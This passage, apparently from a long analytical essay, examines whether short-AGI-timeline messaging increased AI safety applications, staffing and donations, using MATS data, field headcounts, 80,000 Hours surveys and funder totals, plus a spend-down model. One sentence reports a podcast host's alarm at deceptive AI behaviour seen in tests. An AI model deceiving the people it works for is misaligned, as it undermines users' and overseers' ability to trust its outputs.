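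Applying has also become much easier. In winter 2023–24, the researcher Neel Nanda asked people who wanted to work with him to spend about ten hours on a small research problem, and other mentors set demanding questions of their own. Rocket and colleagues accepted that this put off some promising candidates. For summer 2026, MATS shortened the first form so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. MATS deliberately took in more applications at this stage than its mentors could have read, because a language model did the first screening. For autumn 2026, people who had applied for the summer could have MATS pre-fill the form. An hour's work is a much weaker sign that someone means to change careers than ten hours' work, so each later application is probably weaker evidence.

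Applicants can save time with AI as well. For summer 2026, MATS ran their written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI produced a text. In MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 people with enough text to check, or 37%. If none of them would have applied without AI help, about 1,430 applicants would remain, slightly fewer than in summer 2025. That assumption is extreme, because Pangram makes mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to correct their English, and most people who let a chatbot draft an answer would presumably have applied without one. Some of the 2025 applicants must have used AI too. For autumn 2026, MATS banned AI-written applications unless a test allowed them, and warned that it might disqualify offenders. If the autumn count is much lower, the ban may be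 part of the reason.

A poor job market for junior programmers and researchers could push people towards a paid fellowship. Among the summer 2023 fellows, 41% told MATS they might otherwise have worked at a tech company. But recent graduates don't appear to have driven the growth in applications. Multiplying the share at each education level by the total gives about 520 applicants at bachelor's level in both summer 2024 and summer 2025. Over the same year, the number at doctoral level rose from about 240 to 390, which was more than half of the total increase. A shortage of entry-level jobs should have increased applications from bachelor's graduates first. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because people with doctorates can struggle to find work too, and the figures come from the page whose commentary contradicts its own table.

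Pay seems to have mattered less, at least in the early years. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after summer 2023, and the number of applicants fell by 7% the following winter. That was the smallest of the three summer-to-winter drops; the others were 26% and 11%. More than a third of the former fellows MATS surveyed said they would have taken part for free. Later applicants may have different reasons for applying. MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month for winter 2027, so if applications rise again, better pay will be another possible cause.

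### Counting the people in the field

Kidd asked whether his figure of 70% was also the growth rate of AI safety as a whole. The available headcounts suggest that the field grew more slowly. Stephen McAleese, who counted it in 2022 and again for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in September 2025. The total rose from about 400 to 1,100, or about 40% a year.

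Applications would outgrow jobs in any field where more people want to work than employers can pay for. In both 2023 intakes, MATS had too little money to take all the fellows its mentors wanted. The size of a single programme can visibly affect a field this small. The Cognitive Revolution's host said MATS had 446 alumni around the start of 2026, and MATS said about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. That would be about 350 people, equal to almost a third of McAleese's total.

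McAleese searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. If an organisation also did other work, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety. His published lists give each organisation's founding year and one headcount, but not when people joined. In 2022, he drew a curve for earlier years by assuming that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero staff at its founding to its size at the time. This method smooths out any rush of hiring after a particular essay or product launch.

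The entries for organisations founded in 2023 or later add up to about 440 of the roughly 1,100 people, or 40%. Around 135 of those 440 work for three government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments decided to fund these jobs, so an appeal to private donors or graduates could have helped to fill them but couldn't have created them directly.

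Commenters on the 2025 count found both undercounting and overcounting. One pointed out that it counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics. He also noted that Chinese groups were missing, and that his own group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had about 18 people working on technical safety, not the 10 listed. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did relevant work. Another commenter knew of dozens of organisations that McAleese had missed. McAleese accepted much of this and promised changes.

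The 2022 list was narrower than the 2025 one, so the errors in the two counts do not cancel out. McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre at about four people in 2022, and the 2025 list has 25. If only a quarter of those 25 should be counted, the centre grew from four relevant people to about six. The problem extends across the non-technical list. Nearly 300 of the people on it in 2025 work for organisations founded by 2022, three times the 100 or so that McAleese counted in the whole non-technical field that year. Some of those organisations certainly hired, but it is hard to believe that their combined staff tripled. The fivefold growth in non-technical staff is therefore probably a considerable overestimate.

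### The 2022 projection

The forecast in McAleese's first count is a rough substitute for the missing counterfactual. He fitted an exponential curve to technical staff numbers up to 2022 and extended it to 2025, which gave 484 people. His later count was 604, 25% more than projected.

The curve was based on the field's growth before ChatGPT and before the short-timeline appeals of 2025 and 2026. If that growth would otherwise have continued, the gap of 120 is the combined effect of everything that changed after 2022, including the appeals, ChatGPT and its successors, government hiring, and new money from AI companies and donors. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has 50 technical staff on the list, equal to over 40% of the gap.

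The effect of the messages could also be larger than the gap, because other events held the field back. The collapse of FTX, for example, probably eliminated some jobs in the field. If it kept 100 people from joining, everything else together added 220. There is also no strong reason to think the old growth rate would have continued on its own. Small fields often grow quickly and then slow down. If this one would have slowed, the true counterfactual is below 484, and new causes added more people than the gap.

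The changed list of organisations is a more serious problem. McAleese based his 2022 curve on a list of about 20 technical organisations, but his 2025 list contains 39 that were founded in 2022 or earlier. A few may have started after he finished the first list, but he must have overlooked many of the others. Five university groups and centres founded between 2018 and 2022 appear near the end of the 2025 list, out of chronological order, and together have 53 staff. If the first list had been as complete as the second, the curve would have started higher and projected more than 484 people for 2025. The gap of 120 could then disappear or even become negative.

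The fitted growth rates don't help to decide. The rate for technical staff fell from 28% a year in the old model to 21% in the new one, as one would expect if McAleese had added older organisations he'd previously missed. The rate for the number of organisations rose from 14% to 24%. When one commenter thought the 2025 points looked more like a curve levelling off than an exponential, McAleese replied that the year wasn't over and he hadn't yet been able to include all of its new organisations.

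A better comparison would start with the organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022. Old staff pages and tax filings could show how many people worked at each one every year up to 2022, and McAleese could refit his curve to those numbers. The new projection and the 2025 count would then cover the same kinds of organisation.

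## What people say changed their careers

Counts of applicants and staff don't show why people came to AI safety, but researchers can ask them. 80,000 Hours has surveyed its users since its early years, and MATS and the organisers of the EA Survey have put similar questions to fellows and effective altruists. Respondents mostly credit an organisation, a programme or someone they know, partly because they were asked about those things. The published results have no separate category for a forecast of AGI or a new AI model, so someone moved by either would be counted as a success for whichever adviser or fellowship she dealt with next.

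### Counting plan changes

80,000 Hours judges its work partly by "plan changes", cases in which someone altered their career because of its advice. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (80,000 Hours, 2014) defines a significant change as a 20% shift in a person's plans that was plausibly due to the organisation. The organisation had found 107 cases by the end of 2013, more than 60 of them through a survey. In the survey, 80,000 Hours asked readers to be "brutally honest" about whether it had caused them to change their plans significantly, and 66 said yes and 139 said no (80,000 Hours, 2014). Staff then read each person's earlier and later plans to decide which cases met the definition, and warned that these judgements could be biased.

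The definition has changed several times since.

| Period | What 80,000 Hours counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A 20% shift in plans, plausibly due to 80,000 Hours | 14 |
| 2012 | The same | 34 |
| 2013 | The same | 59 |
| 2011–2015 | A new intended career path that the person credited to 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good | 453 |
| 2020 | "Criteria-based" plan changes | 188 |
| 2020 | "Top" plan changes, after removing one old case | 11 |
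| 2022 user survey | "Criteria-based" plan changes | 266 |
| 2011–2022 | All plan changes tracked | 604 |

These figures can't be compared over time, because the later total must rest on a stricter definition. 80,000 Hours gives 604 changes for its whole history to 2022, but the 453 in *Update on number of significant plan changes* and the 188 that 80,000 Hours (2021) tracked in 2020 already add up to 641. 80,000 Hours guesses that the true total was closer to 2,000, because it hears about only a fraction of cases.

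80,000 Hours has also tried to allow for what people would have done anyway. Its 2018 review sorted plan changes into groups by how much difference it thought it had made. The later "criteria-based" test is simpler. The person must have taken a different job or graduate course, and must put the chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours at 30% or more. For the 266 people in the 2022 survey, that implies the organisation caused between about 80 changes, if everyone said 30%, and 266, if everyone said 100%. This range assumes that people can estimate what they would otherwise have done.

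The number of plan changes 80,000 Hours counts depends heavily on how many people it reaches. In 2018 and 2019 it produced fewer than in 2017, despite a bigger budget. It wasn't sure why, but its leading explanation was that its audience had grown dramatically from 2015 to 2017 and many of the new readers were easy to help. A larger audience could likewise cause a future jump in plan changes, even if the advice had become no more persuasive.

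The last user survey was in 2022, so these counts say almost nothing about careers after ChatGPT. Requests for one-to-one advice run two years further. 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives these figures:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Growth on the year before | — | 141% | 158% | 40% | 19% |
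| Advice calls held | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |

Applications grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that period. Growth slowed afterwards, though this doesn't rule out an effect from ChatGPT. Advertising could account for much of the growth in both periods, because 80,000 Hours nearly doubled its spending in 2022 and spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships from 2023 to mid-2025. Applicants also wanted advice about many problems besides AI. The number of calls barely changed after 2022 because the organisation had a limited number of advisers, so an increase in newly worried applicants would not have raised it.

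### What people could credit

In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours as the resource connected with effective altruism that had most influenced their careers, and 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and forum. In the 2024 EA Survey, which used a somewhat different question and covered a wider group, 34% named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good, placing it second to personal connections. A higher figure is expected in the 2022 survey because 80,000 Hours was surveying its own users.

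Respondents to both surveys could credit a programme, and those taking the EA Survey could also credit someone they knew. A short-timeline essay would have been counted only as part of a broad category such as articles and blogs, or in the total for whoever published it. Neither survey had an obvious category for a new AI model.

Open questions avoid this problem. In 2020, Coefficient Giving surveyed people about what had increased their impact and let some of them answer in their own words. 80,000 Hours reports that it tied for the most mentioned factor in those answers, but came fourth when people had to name their top four influences and second when they chose from a list. So its rank depended partly on how the question was asked. Coefficient ran a larger survey in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but hasn't published it. If that survey also had open questions, someone could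 count how many respondents mentioned ChatGPT or a date for AGI.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people said it improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it strengthened their CV, 24 said it gave them professional connections and 21 said a mentor gave them a reference. According to the commentary on the MATS page, connections and credentials dominated and people named skills less often, but skills come first in the page's own table.

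Whichever reading is right, these alumni were explaining what a fellowship did for them after they had chosen to apply, so their answers can't explain why they applied. Credit for MATS also isn't much evidence for short-timeline messaging, because MATS doesn't promote a particular timeline. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he prefers not to voice opinions on timelines loudly, and that MATS supports a broad range of research because nobody knows which forecast is right.

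### An adviser changes its own plans

The clearest recorded case of a timeline changing someone's work is 80,000 Hours itself. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its first reason was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It based this view on the resources going into AI development and the speed of recent progress. It added that governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, and that it was well placed to help people influence them in time. It would keep its older material on other problems online but publish very little new on them, and it would be more selective about which unrelated jobs it listed.

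Timelines had already affected a smaller decision. In 2023, 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service, which finds candidates for employers and had been stopped since January 2021. One reason it gives is that transformative AI seemed more likely to arrive soon than before, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. After the 2025 announcement, the podcast team began hiring so that it could release much more about AI, and the web team built a new section on the subject. These decisions required money and staff time, so they are good evidence that timelines changed what the organisation did.

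They aren't evidence that a forecast first turned the organisation towards AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI. One reader on the EA Forum said the announcement codified what had long been true. A shorter timeline probably led the organisation to do more of what it already favoured, and to do it sooner.

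It is also hard to tell how far other people's messages, rather than AI progress, persuaded 80,000 Hours. It based its announcement's case for a near date on AI progress, but it also thanked people in the movement for encouraging it to check whether its plans matched its beliefs about timelines. Those people seem to have influenced whether it acted on its forecast more than they influenced the forecast itself.

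80,000 Hours has kept its focus on AI through several changes in the forecasts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video for the organisation about experts who had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was shifting back towards earlier dates. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) kept the focus on AI and wrote that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks would likely exist by 2040, "and potentially much sooner". It chose 2040 as a cautious date so that the document wouldn't become outdated, and asked readers not to take it as the organisation's current forecast.

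### What readers objected to

The best-received support for the move was mixed with regret. A reader called Rocky found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" that the old 80,000 Hours would no longer exist. She would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI, because newer and smaller groups couldn't quickly replace a trusted adviser that covered many problems. She also argued that a short timeline made the work of other experts more urgent. If transformative AI was five years away, people who had spent their careers reducing nuclear risks needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

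An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the team had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it first had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey the urgency the team felt. The team would still work on nuclear weapons and pandemics where doing so would help AI go well. The staff member also conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of the usual audience, which "might even reduce our impact on AI". 80,000 Hours was betting that it would reach enough new people to make up for that loss.

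Evidence that the advising organisation changed is much weaker evidence that the people it advises did. Its advisers now seek out people who could contribute to AI safety soon, and its job board gives the most prominence to AI roles. If the share of its advisees who go into AI rises after 2025, that could be because the organisation picks different people and shows them different jobs, without anyone having changed their mind about AGI.

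The results so far can't show whether short-timeline messaging changed people's careers. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports a survey of 91 employers that identified about 181 new placements through the organisation's job board. 80,000 Hours counted placements as new if it had not known of them before, so some may date from earlier years. The employers also saw more weak candidates from the board than in 2024. Interest may have spread to less prepared people, or applying for jobs may just have become easier, and the employers had little way of knowing which.

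It is also early to look for career changes. 80,000 Hours estimates that people change plans one to four years after the year in which they mainly use its services, so someone who read the announcement in 2025 would typically change plans between 2026 and 2029. As of September 2026, the latest review listed in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* covered the second half of 2025.

### Nine million views

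The organisation's most widely seen short-timeline message is a 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. The video came out that July on a new YouTube channel, AI in Context, whose aims include causing career changes. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* by Messinger (2025), who runs the video programme. Viewers had watched for about 1.4 million hours. The video cost roughly $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched.

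Messinger writes that her team has no good data on who watches the videos or whether they change behaviour. She reports likes, comments and about 197,000 new subscribers, but not requests for advice, job applications or donations. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how, which makes it harder to know where to look for an effect. A commenter who works on animal charities asked what the project was meant to achieve, and noted that her field has many documentaries but no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger agreed that measuring impact was her team's biggest open question.

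She guesses that an hour of viewing could be worth anything from a third to one three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Readers spent about 157,000 hours on the site in 2024. At that rate, the video would be worth somewhere between eleven days (4,700 hours) and nearly three years of reading by all the site's readers.

The channel's next video covered a real event in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". By December it had 2.7 million views, less than a third of the previous video's total, but it had been out for three months less and its viewers watched a larger share of it. If the team had tracked how many viewers of each video went on to ask for career advice, it could have compared a dated scenario with news about AI, though only very roughly, because the videos also differed in story, novelty and emotional pull.

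### Four people's accounts

Personal accounts can include a sequence of events that is missing from a survey, and sometimes the sequence doesn't end in a new career. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". He changed his mind about the software because of the tools themselves, not an essay about AGI, and he didn't say that this had led him to AI safety or to any other new job.

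Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) on its podcast that he had visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026 and talked to people with some of the best records of forecasting AI. Many of them put the chance that AI research would become automated that year at about 10%. Todd was "pretty shocked" because he hadn't seriously considered that it could happen so soon. This is a direct report of a short timeline changing someone's beliefs, though the forecasters had presumably formed their views by watching AI improve. Todd didn't change careers, since he had already been working on the subject for years, but he repeated the figure to his listeners while promoting a book of career advice.

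Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, has noticed that neither kind of influence seems to have much effect. He told Kidd on the show that Anthropic's model Claude had turned out far more ethical than he had expected AI to be by then, and that deceptive behaviour in other tests alarmed him. Yet he saw no change of view among people who had thought catastrophe likely or people who had never worried. This is one person's impression, though he interviews AI researchers for a living.

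The fourth account comes from someone the shift put off. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a forum user called BiologyTranslated, who had not yet started university, credits 80,000 Hours with their change of plan from clinical medicine to preventing pandemics, which began when they browsed the site's long list of problems. They write that if the site had offered only AI at the time, they would have felt pushed towards it before they were ready, and would more likely than not have stayed out of effective altruism. They also say that at least 20 committed members of the movement felt alienated or lost after sudden changes of focus.

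BiologyTranslated didn't leave, and wasn't sure the shift was wrong. The main complaint was that it came without warning, and BiologyTranslated softened a little on that too after another user praised the announcement's bluntness. The claim about what would have happened with an AI-only site is as untestable as any plan change that 80,000 Hours counts in its own favour. Still, it describes a harm that the organisation's surveys would miss, since a newcomer who gave up on the first visit would probably never fill one in.

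### Less training, sooner

Todd's 2026 career advice considers three scenarios. In the first, AGI arrives by 2029, and in the last, AI progress levels off for decades. He says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. The same forecast can be a reason for a senior official, who has influence now, to act immediately and for a new graduate, who may have far more influence in ten years, to keep learning.

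A student who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 would usually finish in 2030 or later, after AGI in the first scenario and well before it in the last. Todd doesn't tell people in general to give up on degrees. He told Qureshi that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber instead just because AI may reach office jobs first. But he thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone already torn between a trade and college.

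His advice about entering AI risk work emphasises speed much more. He says people without a background in AI can get into policy, communications or operations jobs within a couple of months. The interview notes recommend an article by one of the organisation's advisers, "How to get into AI safety in 3 months".

It is unclear whether people are training less, and the existing counts are badly suited to finding out. The "criteria-based" test counts leaving a doctorate for a job and leaving a job for a doctorate each as one plan change, so a large move from universities to companies would not show up in the total. The MATS alumni survey records where people work, but its numbers are hard to believe. For the group labelled 8.1, the table puts 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. One person could count under both headings, but the commentary gives a much lower range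 for AI safety organisations, starting at about 50%. To show a trend, MATS would need to publish employers in categories that don't overlap, along with any degrees that alumni gave up.

### Why people's reasons can mislead

Even with a perfect list of answers, people may misremember what they had planned. In its early surveys, 80,000 Hours asked people what they had planned to do before they used its advice, but it asked them afterwards. Someone who drifted from physics into AI over three years may remember a firm plan to stay in physics because that makes a better story. Another person might date her interest in AI risk to ChatGPT's release because many others do, when she had been reading about it since 2019. Asking people about their plans before they see a message, and again later, would avoid this.

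The way an organisation asks can also push people towards a grateful answer. In one invitation, 80,000 Hours told readers that it and its donors needed to know which programmes helped people enough to keep or expand, and that it could learn this only from their stories. It also asked where it had fallen short, but a reader who wanted the podcast to continue would know that a positive answer would help. According to 80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), it drew one respondent to the 2014–15 survey at random for a $200 prize. The prize didn't depend on the answer, so it may have reduced the bias a little by attracting people who had no story to tell.

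The organisation's published stories come from an even narrower group. Katie Hearsum, one of the people whose plan changes it added to its site between 2023 and mid-2025, chairs the board of its charitable foundation. Her story may be accurate, but insiders are easier to find and more willing to be quoted than strangers who read one article and changed jobs.

Several organisations can also truthfully claim credit for the same person's career change. 80,000 Hours (2019) said that its most valuable plan changes had also required the efforts of many other people. For example, it might suggest a career to someone and introduce her to experts, who then help her further. If she would have stayed in her old job had either the suggestion or the experts' help been missing, 80,000 Hours and the experts can each say that she moved because of them. Adding up such claims would count her twice. A forecast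 or a new model that started her thinking might have been just as necessary, but nobody surveys people to measure its effect.

The largest gap in this evidence is the people who never answer surveys. In 80,000 Hours' early evaluation, 66 of 205 survey respondents (32%) reported changing their plans, but the website had about 92,000 visitors in 2013, so those 66 were fewer than one in a thousand visitors. Even the people who reported no change were unusual. 80,000 Hours described the roughly 120 of them in one survey as highly engaged, and thought that some would change their plans later. Readers who were indifferent to an appeal or frightened away by it mostly left no record, so a survey of satisfied users can't show how many of them there were for each person who changed plans.

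## Donation totals and what donors say

Donations are easier to date and measure than career changes, because funders record what they give. Giving to AI safety rose steeply from 2024 to 2026, according to the largest funders' own figures. But a handful of organisations account for most of the increase, and some of them had more to give because cryptocurrencies or AI companies had become more valuable. Several donors who publicly explain their decisions mention how soon AGI might come, but they usually present this as their own conclusion from watching AI improve.

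### Yearly totals

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published totals for longer. It organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and later became one of AI safety's main private donors. The SFF figures below for 2020 to 2024 are sums of the rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the 2025 figure comes from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Tallinn also reports his own giving for some years, most recently in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

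| Year | Coefficient Giving, AI safety ($ million) | SFF, all causes ($ million) | Tallinn, all grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | — | 5.4 | — |
| 2021 | — | 19.4 | 22 |
| 2022 | — | 18.1 | 23 |
| 2023 | — | 42.3 | — |
| 2024 | 168 | 24.0 | 51 |
| 2025 | 351 | 34.3 | — |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 (expected) | 20–40 (estimate) | — |

Dashes mark missing figures. The last two columns overlap because Tallinn pays for grants that SFF recommends. SFF also funds causes other than AI, though *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that AI received about $29 million of the $34.3 million for 2025.

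SFF's funding more than doubled in the year after ChatGPT's release and then fell by 43%, but the 2023 total includes $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised and SFF added at Tallinn's request. Tallinn's own giving in 2024 was more than twice what it had been in 2022, so the drop at SFF doesn't mean that he had lost interest. He must have given the rest of the $51 million through other channels or paid it towards grants from earlier rounds.

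SFF usually announces an estimate before each round, but these estimates may not be a reliable baseline. In 2025 it expected to recommend $10–20 million and recommended $34.3 million. Tallinn may have become more worried during the round, but SFF also exceeded its estimates in both rounds of 2020, long before ChatGPT. Of the 2025 total, $9.7 million is matching pledges, which Tallinn will pay only if other people donate.

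Coefficient's totals have a different problem, because they count commitments rather than a year's spending. It recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Over the previous four years, it gave Epoch less than half that total, or less than $8.5 million a year. Epoch's yearly support has grown to more than 2.6 times its earlier average, but if the 2026 total includes the whole commitment, it overstates that year's spending by about $45 million. A funder that switches from one-year to three-year grants can triple its commitments for a year without increasing any charity's yearly funding.

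### A few decisions can look like a trend

Based on the estimates in Manifund's digest, the four largest funders gave 94% of the listed total for 2025. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, account for nearly two thirds of the expected increase in 2026. Coefficient approved a single grant of $160 million, almost as much as it gave the whole field in 2024, for Resolution, a new AI safety research organisation.

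If an appeal led 1,000 small donors to give an extra $10,000 each, they would add $10 million, less than 2% of the 2025 total. Their gifts are also hard to trace. For example, Forethought, a charity that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, accepts donations through the platforms Giving What We Can and Every.org, and from accounts that donors may have filled years earlier. Tracking a small donor's giving would require combining records from several of these sources without counting the same gift twice.

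Figures for the Long-Term Future Fund, which accepts public donations and gives small grants to individuals and new projects, don't fill the gap. One version of Manifund's digest puts the fund's 2025 grants at $1.2 million, and another puts them at $3 million. The second version notes that earlier payouts were higher and that the fund hadn't published a payout report in a long time. The fund was also reorganising and has since become the Transformative AI Fund, so its small total could reflect that disruption rather than less interest from donors.

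Manifund observes that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long supported AI safety, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from people new to the cause. So the increase has come mostly from people who already took the risks seriously. Messaging could have persuaded them to give sooner, but there is little sign that public appeals have brought in a new group of major donors.

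Recording errors can also look like trends. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, first found a steady decline in grants across the effective altruism movement since 2022, with AI funding apparently displacing global health funding. Readers then supplied figures for funders he had left out, and one warned that Coefficient's public database might lack up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. With the extra data, Jacco no longer endorsed some of his conclusions, including the overall decline. He had also estimated some 2025 totals by doubling the figures for the first half of the year, so a funder that publishes most of its grants in January or July could appear to have changed its priorities simply because of when it published them.

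### FTX and cryptocurrency

FTX's collapse in November 2022 affected more than the charities FTX had funded directly. A commenter on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* (2023) argues that FTX's money had allowed Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) to give more to EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund.

The starting year of a comparison can hide or exaggerate an effect of short-timeline messaging, because 2022 was an unusually rich year for donations and FTX's money was gone by 2023. SFF's 2023 total could have been large because ChatGPT had made Tallinn more worried, because he was helping charities that FTX had left short of money, or both.

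Cryptocurrency explains more of Tallinn's giving. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, each year from 2020 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023) give the results for 2021 and 2022.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
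| Lowest price of ether | $718 | $994 | $2,100 |
| Minimum he had promised | $14.4 million | $19.9 million | $42 million |
| Amount he gave | $22 million | $23 million | $51 million |

The minimum Tallinn had pledged to give nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 because the price of ether rose, while his actual giving rose 2.3-fold. He gave more than the minimum, but he would have had to give at least $42 million in 2024 even if his views about AI hadn't changed. The pledge has now ended, so his later giving should be better evidence of his current priorities, although it still depends on his wealth.

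### Wealth from AI, and plans to spend it

The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, by Manifund's count, and may give $250 million in 2026. Its stake in OpenAI gains value when the company does well. Within a few months, a much better model could increase the foundation's wealth, lead forecasters to expect AGI sooner and prompt urgent essays. Donations and short-timeline messages would then rise together even if no donor had read the essays.

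The prospect of this wealth can also affect people who have none of it. Emily Oehlsen expects new donors at Coefficient, and that would be a reason for her to give sooner even if she expected AGI in 2045, as long as their money was likely to arrive before then.

Coefficient's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending consistent with its founders' ambition to spend down their fortune. A foundation that plans to give away everything has to increase its giving at some point, whatever its views on AI. This explains growth before 2025 better than growth after it, because if Good Ventures was already near its intended level in March 2025, the plan alone doesn't explain why Coefficient's AI safety commitments roughly tripled the following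 year.

Staffing limits how quickly Coefficient can give. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, each grantmaker it doesn't hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient also simplified its approvals in 2026, so a typical grant now needs agreement from only the main investigator and one other person. It took 12 days from the first conversation to decide on a $10 million grant for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety. Oehlsen says shorter timelines were one reason for moving faster, but hiring and faster approval can release money that donors set aside long before. The forecast of shorter timelines may therefore have affected when the money went out more than whether it was given.

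Donations can also pay for short-timeline messaging. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, was due to receive about $2 million from SFF's 2025 round. A commenter on Tallinn's report of his 2024 giving wrote that the project had started in significant part because of him. If funding and short-timeline messaging increase over the same period, part of the reason may be that donors who already expected AGI soon paid people to write about it.

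### How much faster a donor should give

A simple model helps to judge how large an effect a new forecast could have. Imagine a donor with a fixed fortune who thinks that her money will be useless to charity once AGI arrives. She makes three further assumptions:

- AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, however long she has already waited. If *h* is the yearly rate of arrival and *m* is the median wait, then *h* = ln 2 / *m*, where ln 2 is about 0.693.
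- The good she does in a year grows with the logarithm of what she spends, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $2 million to $4 million.
- She gives later benefits less weight for other reasons, at a discount rate *d*.

Spending in year *t* counts for less because of the discount rate and because AGI may have arrived by then. Together these reduce its expected value at a yearly rate of *d* + *h*. If her investments earn a return of *r*, her spending should grow at a rate of *r* − *d* − *h*. At any other growth rate, she could do more good by moving a dollar from one year to another.

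Suppose she spends a constant share *s* of her remaining fortune. Her fortune, and therefore her spending, grows at *r* − *s*. The two growth rates match only when *s* = *d* + *h*, so the best yearly share is:

*s* = *d* + ln 2 / *m*

The return on her investments cancels out. With a discount rate of 2%, the formula gives:

| Median wait for AGI | Share of the fortune to spend each year |
|---|---|
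| 20 years | 5.5% |
| 10 years | 8.9% |
| 5 years | 15.9% |
| 2 years | 36.7% |

In this model, a donor with $100 million who moved her median AGI forecast from 20 years away to 5 would increase her giving from about $5.5 million a year to $15.9 million. She would also use up her fortune faster, so if AGI still hadn't arrived after about ten years, she would be giving less each year than if she had kept the longer forecast.

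The size of the increase depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending diminishes. Suppose investments return 5% a year. If the benefit grew with the square root of spending, which flattens out more slowly than a logarithm, the same change of forecast would raise the share from 5.9% to 26.7%. If the benefit of an extra dollar were inversely proportional to the square of spending, the share would rise only from 5.2% to 10.4%. Believing in a short timeline always speeds up giving in the model, doubling the share in the second case and more than quadrupling it in the first.

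Growing wealth can produce the same increase in giving. A donor whose forecast stays at 20 years while her fortune grows from $100 million to $290 million will also give $15.9 million a year. Donation records show only what she gave, so a researcher would need to know her wealth to tell whether her forecast had changed. For people whose money is in AI companies, wealth and forecasts would probably change together.

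If Coefficient meets its expectation, its AI commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The donor in the model would give six times as much, without getting richer, only if her median timeline fell from 20 years to a little over two. Coefficient's forecast may have changed less than that, because it can also increase its AI commitments by moving money from other causes, working with other donors and spending money it had previously held back.

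When a reader asked Tallinn whether he had an end-game plan for his giving in light of his timelines, he answered, "no plan, my timelines are quite uncertain." He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't at all obvious what to spend it on. His answer casts doubt on the assumption that good projects are always available. In the model, giving away a third of a fortune in one year is only less efficient than spreading it out, but a real donor with few good projects to choose from could waste much of the money.

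### Donating sooner, but to what?

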